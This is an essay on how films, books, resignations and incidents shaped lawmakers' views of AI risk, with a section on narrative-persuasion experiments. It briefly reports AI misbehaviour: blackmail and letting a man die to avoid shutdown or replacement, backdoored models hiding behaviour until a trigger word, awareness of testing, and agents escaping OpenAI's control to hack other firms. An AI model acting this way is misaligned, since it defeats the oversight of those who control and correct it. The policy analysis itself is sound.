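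According to the transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP, he told members that the clip showed "the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army". He said the army was a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities" and can act without human intervention. He then said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" and would use it to surveil and suppress Americans. After quoting a remark attributed to OpenAI's chief scientist about building a bunker before releasing AGI, he announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

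The speech conflates the danger of machines that no government commands, as in *The Matrix*, with that of an AGI that spies on Americans for Beijing, as its owners intend. The difference matters for policy because fear of the machines gives every country a reason to slow down, while America has a reason to hurry if it fears China. Krishnamoorthi partly separated the two dangers when he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people know that it is safe.

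There is no sign that the film caused his concern. He was already working on the bill when he played the clip, and he presented it as a famous scene that would help colleagues picture AGI.

Neither those colleagues nor the witnesses mentioned it again. Beall did repeat the remark about a bunker in his own opening statement. That remark also came from a popular source, *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, published the month before. But by the time Beall spoke, one scientist's remark had become a claim that the architects of these systems were "purchasing remote bunkers".

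When members asked about AI acting against people's wishes, they mostly drew on laboratory research and what the witnesses had told them. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off. He asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic's researchers had shown that an AI can hide bad behaviour until a trigger word sets it off. He added that a team would need about a month to check one model for this, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

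Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and where the red line should be. Beall drew it at the point where an AGI could build its own successors. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China, Russia or the United States could lose control of an advanced system and leave the whole world to deal with it. She ran out of time and asked for written answers. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts proposed an agreement similar to the Geneva Conventions. Ro Khanna of California asked whether high-risk uses should require outside checks. Clark thought such a requirement would be premature until there were agreed tests.

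Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. He then asked whether safety work might make America lose the race. Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars.

Krishnamoorthi's strongest point also came from research. He described an experiment in which an AI called Alex let a man die to avoid being replaced, and he got Clark to confirm it. Clark noted that the test scenario was extreme, but the result was real and came from Clark's own company, so it is much better evidence than a scene from a film.

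Transformer's newsletter that week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, said the lawmakers had shown a grasp of the subject "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". It quoted Krishnamoorthi on his bill but did not mention the clip. So the film did not prevent a serious discussion or put off an observer who cared about AGI.

It is harder to show that the clip helped. Members and their staff tend to prepare questions before a hearing, and Dunn had taken his from a recent issue of Clark's newsletter. Many of the other members talked about chips, electricity and jobs. The transcript doesn't record how people in the room reacted, but the clip probably made little difference to them. It might have mattered more to people watching at home, who would have been more familiar with Keanu Reeves than with the tests at Anthropic.

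### *Star Trek*, Frankenstein and other shorthand

Sunak and Elon Musk spoke in front of an audience in London on 2 November 2023, just after the AI safety summit. They discussed humanoid robots that could chase people, the need for an off switch, and films in which somebody has to turn the machine off. The films gave them an easy way to talk about losing control, but Sunak had already announced the summit in June and set up a government team to study the most powerful models before this conversation.

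A politician who refers to science fiction may be praising AI rather than expressing concern about it. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, covers a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, where Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said that AI in one company's factories was "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen". He meant it as praise, and later asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the gloomiest question, which was whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction", but he didn't mention a film. Counting references to science fiction would therefore have wrongly suggested that Burlison was more alarmed than Crane.

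Frankenstein's monster, from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel and its many film versions, was a popular image for AI in September 2026. *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) covers lawmakers who wanted AI rules before the midterm elections, though the headline doesn't name the speaker. That same week Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that AI could become a monster on the loose, according to Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026).

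The Frankenstein image suited the news. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several current employees had backed him up. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. The Frankenstein line makes one good point, that the warning comes from the people who made the technology, but it doesn't explain how an AI might escape or what anyone should do about it.

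Vance drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same story, using it to criticize the AI companies. Politicians have used *Frankenstein* both to call for regulation and to rebuke the companies that ask for it, so they probably reached their conclusions before turning to the story.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited real incidents when they asked congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. By contrast, in June 2025 Krishnamoorthi had used a film to show Congress a rogue AI.

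These films hadn't settled the argument over AI risk. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump was calling the danger a "hoax", and no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass.

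## Interviews and public warnings by well-known figures

A warning in an interview or a social media post reaches officials differently from a book or a film. A named person vouches for it, so listeners can ask what that person knows and stands to gain, and colleagues and opponents can answer the same day. Many officials also hear it at once, mostly without choosing to, which weakens the selection effect. Brad Sherman had to pick up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but hardly anyone in Washington could have missed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. However, officials who hear a warning in the same week also follow the same news and face the same lobbyists and voters, so it is hard to tell which of these influenced them.

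### Hawking, Musk and Hinton

In spring 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote an article about AI with three other scientists, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They opened with the new film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose friends upload his mind to a computer. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was tempting but could be "our worst mistake in history". They complained that very few people were doing serious research on the risks. The Independent put Hawking's name in its headline, although Russell was the group's AI specialist.

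The film did badly at the box office, and no official seems to have cited the article as a reason for acting on AI. The article's clearest link with Congress came twelve years later, when Tegmark briefed senators.

In July 2017, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilization and asked them to regulate it before a disaster occurred. He said people would not react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would want to regulate AI before understanding it. Musk replied that the government should start by learning more.

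John Hickenlooper, then the Democratic governor of Colorado, told NPR that "you could have heard a pin drop" while Musk was speaking. Hickenlooper later became a senator and in 2024 co-sponsored a bill on outside audits of AI systems. By then ChatGPT had been out for more than a year and many of his colleagues were also writing AI bills, so Musk's speech seven years earlier does little to explain Hickenlooper's support for the bill.

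Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk. He told the New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. He has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). President Biden warned AI executives three days after the interview appeared, but he had already voiced a similar concern in April.

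Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has made more use of Hinton than any other politician has. They appeared together at Georgetown University in November 2025, and Sanders brought Hinton to the Senate the following September. Sanders had been attacking the power of technology billionaires for years, so he probably sought out Hinton because of what he already believed.

### September 2026, day by day

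On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He had spent three years on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not accuse either of faking it. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should be making this decision alone.

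Coxon's colleagues began to back him up that night. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to NDTV, he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about what would come once AI began to improve itself. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Coxon had been at the company for four months, so his warning was easier to dismiss than Hubinger's.

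On Wednesday Coxon gave an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, though he still owned some of OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its rivals, but he feared that pressure to race would force a company to cut corners. He found the word "doom" "kind of silly". When asked about the state of the technology, he said that models' awareness of being tested was once science fiction but had become a daily part of working with them.

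That same day Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. OpenAI also contacted congressional offices, urging them to pass a safety law.

By Thursday the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had called the risk "scary as hell". On the television programme *The View* he said he was working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

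Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described the reaction as broader than the one to earlier warnings from the same companies, because it drew in lawmakers who don't often take a strong position on AI. By Friday dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for action. But the House had only four days left in session before the midterm elections, and Solender reported that its Republican leaders planned a vote on data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader.

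On Wednesday 16 September, Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. Hinton and Tegmark spoke, along with Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated that summer's breach at Hugging Face. The briefing was scheduled to last an hour on Capitol Hill, with no listed speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Afterwards Tegmark said concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark has campaigned on AI risk for more than a decade and wants a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, so he had reasons to describe the briefing as a success.

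A week later, on 23 September, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. He had promised a bill within days of Coxon's post, but he was not new to the issue, having called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025.

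Very few laws have followed. People close to the talks said the bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating might appear within a week and was the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the election. Neither that bill nor Sanders's appears to have become law. House Democrats had discussed a select committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas, and their victory in the November midterms makes one more likely. Some members of existing committees resent the idea because they would lose some authority over AI.

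### How much of it was Coxon?

Sources with knowledge of the Senate talks told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill by Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Coxon can't have given the senators the idea for the legislation, because Thune told Reuters in late July, about six weeks before Coxon's post, that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Coxon may have hurried them along, or given them a better story to tell about a bill they were already writing.

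Others had said much the same thing before Coxon. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, which drew about a million views in two days. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development. Congress responded much more strongly to Coxon. Fame can't explain the difference, because Hinton was far more famous than Coxon, and neither can Coxon's argument, because it wasn't new.

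The news had changed most. Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) list the year's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. In March Anthropic found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and in April it began a project to head off a cybersecurity crisis. In May AI agents started to escape from OpenAI's control and reach the internet. They broke into other companies in July, and OpenAI admitted part of this at the end of the month. In August outside investigators found that it was worse than the company had first suggested. The sequence is not in doubt, though the three writers have every reason to stress such events.

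By September, members of Congress could cite an actual event, the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman about plans for a Senate investigation of OpenAI's part in it and asked 16 questions. Cotra attended the briefing on 16 September because it also dealt with the attack.

The public was also angry about AI for other reasons. Lichtenberg argues that Coxon's post reached people who had turned against data centres that spring. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI risk, had also been in cinemas that spring.

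The midterms, two months away, also gave members of Congress a reason to speak about AI, since a statement had almost no downside and might win votes. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wants the select committee, told Politico that AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters at home, and perhaps the top one. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to deal with in 2027, once they had a majority.

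Luck may also explain some of the difference. Lichtenberg cites the availability cascade, a concept from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. A cascade can start with something as arbitrary as which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. So 150 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

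The escaped agents are probably the largest single cause of Congress's alarm, and Coxon's post the main reason the alarm peaked in the second week of September. His post might have had little more effect than Leike's if the events of the summer had not happened. Some members would still have pressed for a law without the post, but fewer would have spoken up in the same few days.

### Ted Lieu and the specific harm

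Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, shows how incidents can matter more than warnings. In January 2023 he wrote in the New York Times that AI freaked him out and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and was less alarmed. He told Politico in 2024 that if people simply said they were scared of the most advanced models, maybe everyone should be scared, but he would need more than that to legislate: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm".

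At the time, Politico described a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta that had persuaded several lawmakers to tone down their worries. Lieu's question was still fair, because Hinton and others had described a catastrophe without being able to point to a case, and it is hard to write a law against an outcome when nobody can say which act to forbid.

By September 2026 Lieu was pushing a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran to make developers include a "kill switch" that a person can use, and he had privately proposed the select committee to his party's leaders. LaCasse reports that he reiterated the need for a kill switch after Coxon resigned, which suggests he had already settled on it. Between his 2024 position and this one, AI agents had escaped from a company and attacked another, a problem that a kill switch directly addresses. Lieu may have had other reasons, including the election,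 but the incident provided what he had said was missing in 2024, while Coxon mostly repeated the kind of general warning that had not been enough for Lieu.

### What the sceptics objected to

Many lawmakers were unmoved, and several Republicans explained why in Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Cruz, who had called the risk scary two weeks earlier, now saw "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies". Rent-seeking means using government to gain money or protection from competitors, and Cruz thought the companies were asking for regulation that would lock in their dominance.

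Rick Scott of Florida was reminded of his time as governor, when, he said, people asked him for regulation all the time because they didn't want any competition. He added that people with families shouldn't be building something that is going to kill them. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". He did not want to slow down, because China was not slowing down, but he wanted the companies to put their engineering effort into safety.

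The suspicion is reasonable in OpenAI's case, because the company was lobbying for a national law that week and was more likely than a start-up to be able to afford to comply. It fits Coxon less well. He had given up his Anthropic shares and said he was leaving the industry, so it is hard to see how new rules would have made him money, although his OpenAI shares weaken this point slightly. Scott's remark about families is the better objection to the people who stayed. They reply with an argument from OpenAI's founding, that somebody else would build it anyway.

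Cruz's two statements are also compatible, because a senator can find the technology frightening and still distrust the companies that ask him to regulate it. Cruz was writing his own bill throughout this period.

The bluntest sceptic, the senior Democrat on one House committee, who declined to be named, told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that anyone who made such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a select committee, partly so that the lawmaker's own staff would not have to learn a great deal about the subject.

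None of these four brought up science fiction. They asked who would profit from the warning and whether to believe the person giving it, questions people can ask only when they know who that person is. Someone trying to persuade them would gain little by avoiding mention of killer robots, and more from a speaker with nothing to sell and an incident that investigators had confirmed. That may be why Sanders invited Cotra and left out the companies.

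### Trump and "super intelligence"

President Trump had introduced the label for AI that Vance used. On 22 September he said that official documents would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). A week later he signed an executive order to replace the old term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). So when he declared on 6 November that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", he meant roughly that he supported AI.

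Previty (2026) reports in *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* that Trump also promised to work with states that wanted to expand the technology. He made the promise three days after the midterms, and it suggests that he was thinking about where to build rather than about Coxon or Hinton.

The warnings had not impressed Trump in September. He called the danger a hoax, and on the 21st he scoffed at people who said everyone would be dead and insisted that robots would not be attacking anyone soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). At the end of the month, he ended a press session when a reporter began to challenge him about the hoax claim (Wilkins, *Trump Handlers Cut Event*, 2026).

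Trump sounded more cautious after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, though he still rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). There was little detail, and Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found little to report from the trip beyond a joint statement.

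The meeting was the obvious prompt for these remarks, and the subject had been on the two governments' agenda for months. US officials expected Trump to discuss AI guardrails with Xi in Beijing in May, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). That week, Shivaram noted a shift in how Trump and the people around him talked about AI (*How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, 2026). By June Trump had signed an order for voluntary testing of advanced models (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*), and in late September he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

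Much of this came before Coxon's post, and nobody seems to have reported that an interview, a book or a film prompted it. "Too super" may reflect real unease, but it is also a pun on the name Trump had given the technology two months earlier.

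## How stories change beliefs about danger

After President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible*, his aide Bruce Reed said the president had seen plenty more to worry about. Nobody can test whether the film had that effect on Biden, but psychologists can test whether stories make people more worried about real dangers. They assign stories at random and compare the groups afterwards, which largely removes the selection effect that makes it so hard to judge how stories influenced readers like Musk and Sherman. However, the participants are mostly students and paid volunteers, and very few of the stories are about AI.

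### Absorption and resistance

Narrative transportation is a state in which a person's attention, feelings and mental images are all absorbed in the events of a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, explained how it could change beliefs. They started from the theory that people accept what they read by default and need effort to disbelieve it. An absorbed reader has little attention to spare for that effort and doesn't want to interrupt the story to argue with it. Facts that contradict the story become harder to recall. The reader also grows fond of the characters and starts to treat what happens to them a bit like personal experience. And because people expect a story to entertain them, they aren't wary of it as they would be of an advertisement.

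Green and Brock gave 97 students a nine-page story, "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The students rated how absorbed they had been, then gave their views on matters the story only implied. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the other half did. They scored 11.35 on an index against 10.26, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The more absorbed students also wanted tighter limits on psychiatric patients, though that difference was more likely than the first to be due to chance.

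Green and Brock told some of the students that the story was a newspaper report and others that it came from a fiction magazine. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were and almost none to their beliefs. So knowing that the Entity is invented may do little to stop the film from changing a president's beliefs.

In a second experiment, 69 students went back over the same story and circled any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 on average, and the others between 10 and 11. This fits the idea that absorption lowers resistance, but the cause could also run the other way, since someone who keeps noticing mistakes will find it hard to get absorbed.

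Most of these results share a weakness, because they compare absorbed readers with bored ones rather than readers with non-readers. To address this, Green and Brock asked 50 students for their views five to nine weeks before the reading, and found that these views did not predict who would become absorbed. Their last experiment, with 258 students, gives better evidence that absorption is a cause. They used reading instructions to make some students less absorbed, and beliefs that matched the story were weaker in those students too.

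Green and Appel (2024) write in *Narrative Transportation* that attention rises and falls during a story, and that absorbed people can think more about their own lives. If the story contradicts their experience, they may become critical and less absorbed. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at a college fraternity reunion, and those who found the story more realistic were more absorbed. By this logic, an AI engineer might keep questioning the realism of *Dead Reckoning*, while a politician with no technical background would have fewer reasons to resist the story.

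### Dangers without a history

A story can also affect beliefs after it has ended, because it gives people an example to remember. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. It often works, since common things are easy to recall, but it goes wrong when an example is memorable for some other reason, such as a film's special effects.

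In 2023, the cryptographer Matthew Green complained that part of the AI safety community consisted of people who had watched *The Terminator* too many times. The political scientist Daniel Drezner replied in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people bring up the film because there are very few historical examples of the world nearly ending, and fewer still in which a new technology was to blame. Someone worried about a flood or an epidemic can remember a real one. For AGI, the best real comparison Drezner could find was "gain-of-function" research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He was surprised that people did not mention *The Terminator* more often. Experts were short of real examples too, and the investor Ian Hogarth turned to *Jurassic Park* when he warned about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times.

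If he is right, people should rely less on fiction once real examples exist. There was some sign of this in 2026, when Senators Hawley and Blumenthal cited actual hacking by AI agents in their letter. But Vance and Trump were still talking about Skynet and robot attacks that same month. The breach at Hugging Face is a precedent for AI agents escaping and doing damage, but human extinction still has no precedent, so fiction can influence beliefs about it as much as before.

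Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic experiences*, went further and proposed that people process a story as if they had witnessed its events, even impossible ones. This leaves a "synthetic experience" in memory, which can change a belief, reinforce it or displace knowledge from better sources. They thought this happened to political elites as well as the public. Their main example was the influence of Tom Clancy's thrillers on American thinking about the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

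It is not settled whether people store facts from stories separately from what they know about the world. Green and Brock mention early evidence that they do, and later evidence that readers pick up false claims from fiction, such as that mental illness is contagious.

The Clancy example is weaker than the theory. When Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues (2019) debated the article in *Popular Culture Matters*, David Sylvan pointed out that politicians who cited Clancy may have read him because they already held those beliefs, which would again be a selection effect. Valerie Hudson doubted that public admissions of influence could prove much, given how many stories any one person knows. Daniel and Musgrave replied that even the most elite audiences have limited attention for vetted knowledge, so something else must fill the gaps. Their reply is a good reason to look for an influence, but it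 doesn't answer Sylvan's objection.

### Stories and probability

Even if a film leaves a president with something like a memory, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that it should count for almost nothing as evidence. He named the mistake of counting it "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and set out the argument in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

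Writers choose events because they make a good story, so audiences can't judge how likely an event is from how often they see it in films. Yudkowsky cites Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more probable than human heroes winning a war against robots.

Even a novelist who tries to be realistic has to choose one course of events and fill in the details, while a forecaster can admit uncertainty or assign probabilities to several outcomes. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent developments, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

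Yudkowsky argues that stories influence which possibilities people consider in the first place. He counts evidence in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, so ten bits would pick out one future from about a thousand. If it takes 100 bits to single out a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix*, he says, a person needs about 98 of them just to have a good reason to consider it. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped gathering that evidence. The discussion then turns to who would win a war between humans and machines, instead of what other kinds of AI there could be.

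He argues that a film is "not believed, but it is cognitively available", and that people cite it as they would a historical case. They point out that building a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if that had happened in another country.

The usual reply is that a story can bring a possibility to mind without being evidence for it. *The Wrath of Khong*, Slaughter's military study of science fiction and space policy, similarly concluded that science fiction did not help people evaluate the stakes of a decision or predict whether a policy would succeed, but could help them investigate new policy options. On this view, an official who sees a film about an AI that deceives its operators should ask an expert whether a real AI could do this.

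Yudkowsky's argument about bits partly answers this reply, because a film that suggests the wrong possibility can waste everyone's time. Which view is right probably depends on what the official had already considered. Even a silly film might help a minister who had never imagined that an AI could disobey, but a minister who already knew about the problem would get only the details from it, which are the least reliable part.

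Yudkowsky's argument applies less strongly to *AI 2027*. He accepts that an author's choices can be weak evidence of what the author expects, so Kokotajlo's best guess has some value as testimony. But the scenario still follows one path, and a reader may remember that path better than the uncertainty around it.

Yudkowsky also expected a two-hour film to distort a person's judgement a lot, partly because psychologists then thought that glimpsing a single word could shift people's estimates. Researchers have since failed to replicate the results of many such experiments, and the effects in experiments on robots and AI have mostly been smaller than he feared.

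### Killer robots and Doomsday articles

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested how science fiction influences views about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter describe the experiment, published in 2018, in an article for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, some of whom read about "killer robots" and others about "autonomous weapons". They also varied when people answered questions about which science-fiction films and programmes they had seen. Half answered these questions before giving their views, which put the films in their minds, and half answered them afterwards.

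Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had just been reminded of the films, but this held only for the keenest fans. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

The fans chose what to watch, and people who already distrust machines may simply enjoy films about bad ones. The reminder is better evidence because it was assigned at random, but it worked only in a small part of the sample. The experiment also tested people's memory of films they had seen in the past, and the result could be different soon after watching one. Even so, the result is awkward for Drezner, who cites Carpenter and Young for the idea that fictional references prime an audience, because the references in this experiment primed very few people.

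An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase "killer robots" made no difference to public support for a ban, although it did seem to affect media coverage. Fiction could still reach officials through journalists who like the phrase.

A film about a robot doesn't have to make people afraid. Appel and co-authors showed one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and another group a different film. The first group had a clearer understanding of such robots afterward, and this understanding was associated with a stronger sense of connection to them. The researchers argue that science fiction can give meaning to technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting.

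Stories can also change beliefs that have little to do with the technology in them. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to support radical and violent political action. A researcher who asked only about fear of the fictional danger would have missed this effect.

Recent experiments on AI catastrophic risk use articles instead of films. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views on AI, read a packet of texts and gave their views again. One packet, called "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers included it to check whether a single reading session could shift views enough to detect.

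*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) studied a more relevant audience, AI experts, and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages to read. One was from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, chosen as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The others were a warning by Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and an ordinary WIRED article that did not mention AGI. This design is closer to what happens when a vice president reads *AI 2027*. But the passages differ in author and argument as well as in vividness, so it would be hard to tell which of these differences had changed an expert's view.

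In both studies, people answered questions soon after reading, so their answers reflect first reactions better than settled beliefs. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned officials to watch a film about AI.

### Feeling closer to a risk

The best recent evidence on stories about unfamiliar dangers comes from two experiments that were not about AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. It asks about a participant's circumstances, writes an opening in which the failure affects that person, and suggests the next few words whenever the person pauses.

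In the first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, participants wrote for six minutes about having to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared them with people who read an expert-written vignette on the same subject, and with people who used the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterwards everyone answered questions about how close the risk felt to their own lives and what the government should do about it.

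The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations. The last column is a rough estimate of the effect of the ordinary vignette alone, calculated by subtracting the first column of figures from the second.

| Outcome | Personal story v. vignette | Personal story v. irrelevant writing | Vignette v. irrelevant writing (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
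| Felt closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Policy attitudes, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) | −0.06 |
| Policy attitudes, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

If 100 people who have read the vignette were ranked by how close the risk feels to them, a typical person would rank above about 50 of them. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising that person's score by 0.36 standard deviations would put them above about 64. The same calculation gives about 56 for attitudes to science funding (0.16) and about 71 for satellites (0.54).

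This is a simplification, because the gain in closeness was mostly among people who would otherwise have felt that the issue had very little to do with them.

The last column of the table matters most for leaders, because they watch and read ordinary stories rather than write personalized ones. The vignettes seem to have made both risks feel a good deal closer while hardly changing what people wanted the government to do. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), a study of local decision-making, similarly found that stories full of lived experience raised readers' respect for people with other views but did not directly shift the readers' own positions. So an aide's report that a film made a danger vivid to a president may well be true, but it is weak evidence of any effect on policy.

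Ashkinaze and colleagues think the personal stories changed attitudes to satellites more than attitudes to science funding because people had not made up their minds about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. In the first experiment, participants who knew little about science funding moved by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the vignette group, while those who knew more hardly moved. The researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, so other differences between the two experiments could be responsible.

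Their results also raise a question about Green and Brock's theory. Attitudes seemed to change mainly because the risk felt relevant to people's own lives, and absorption in the story added little. If so, a gripping film about a distant catastrophe might change attitudes less than a dull film about a threat to viewers' own savings.

Vivid details also had drawbacks. The 14-month wait was among the things participants most often praised and most often criticized, because it helped some picture the problem but others disputed it. One person found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so caught up in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy.

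### From volunteers to officials

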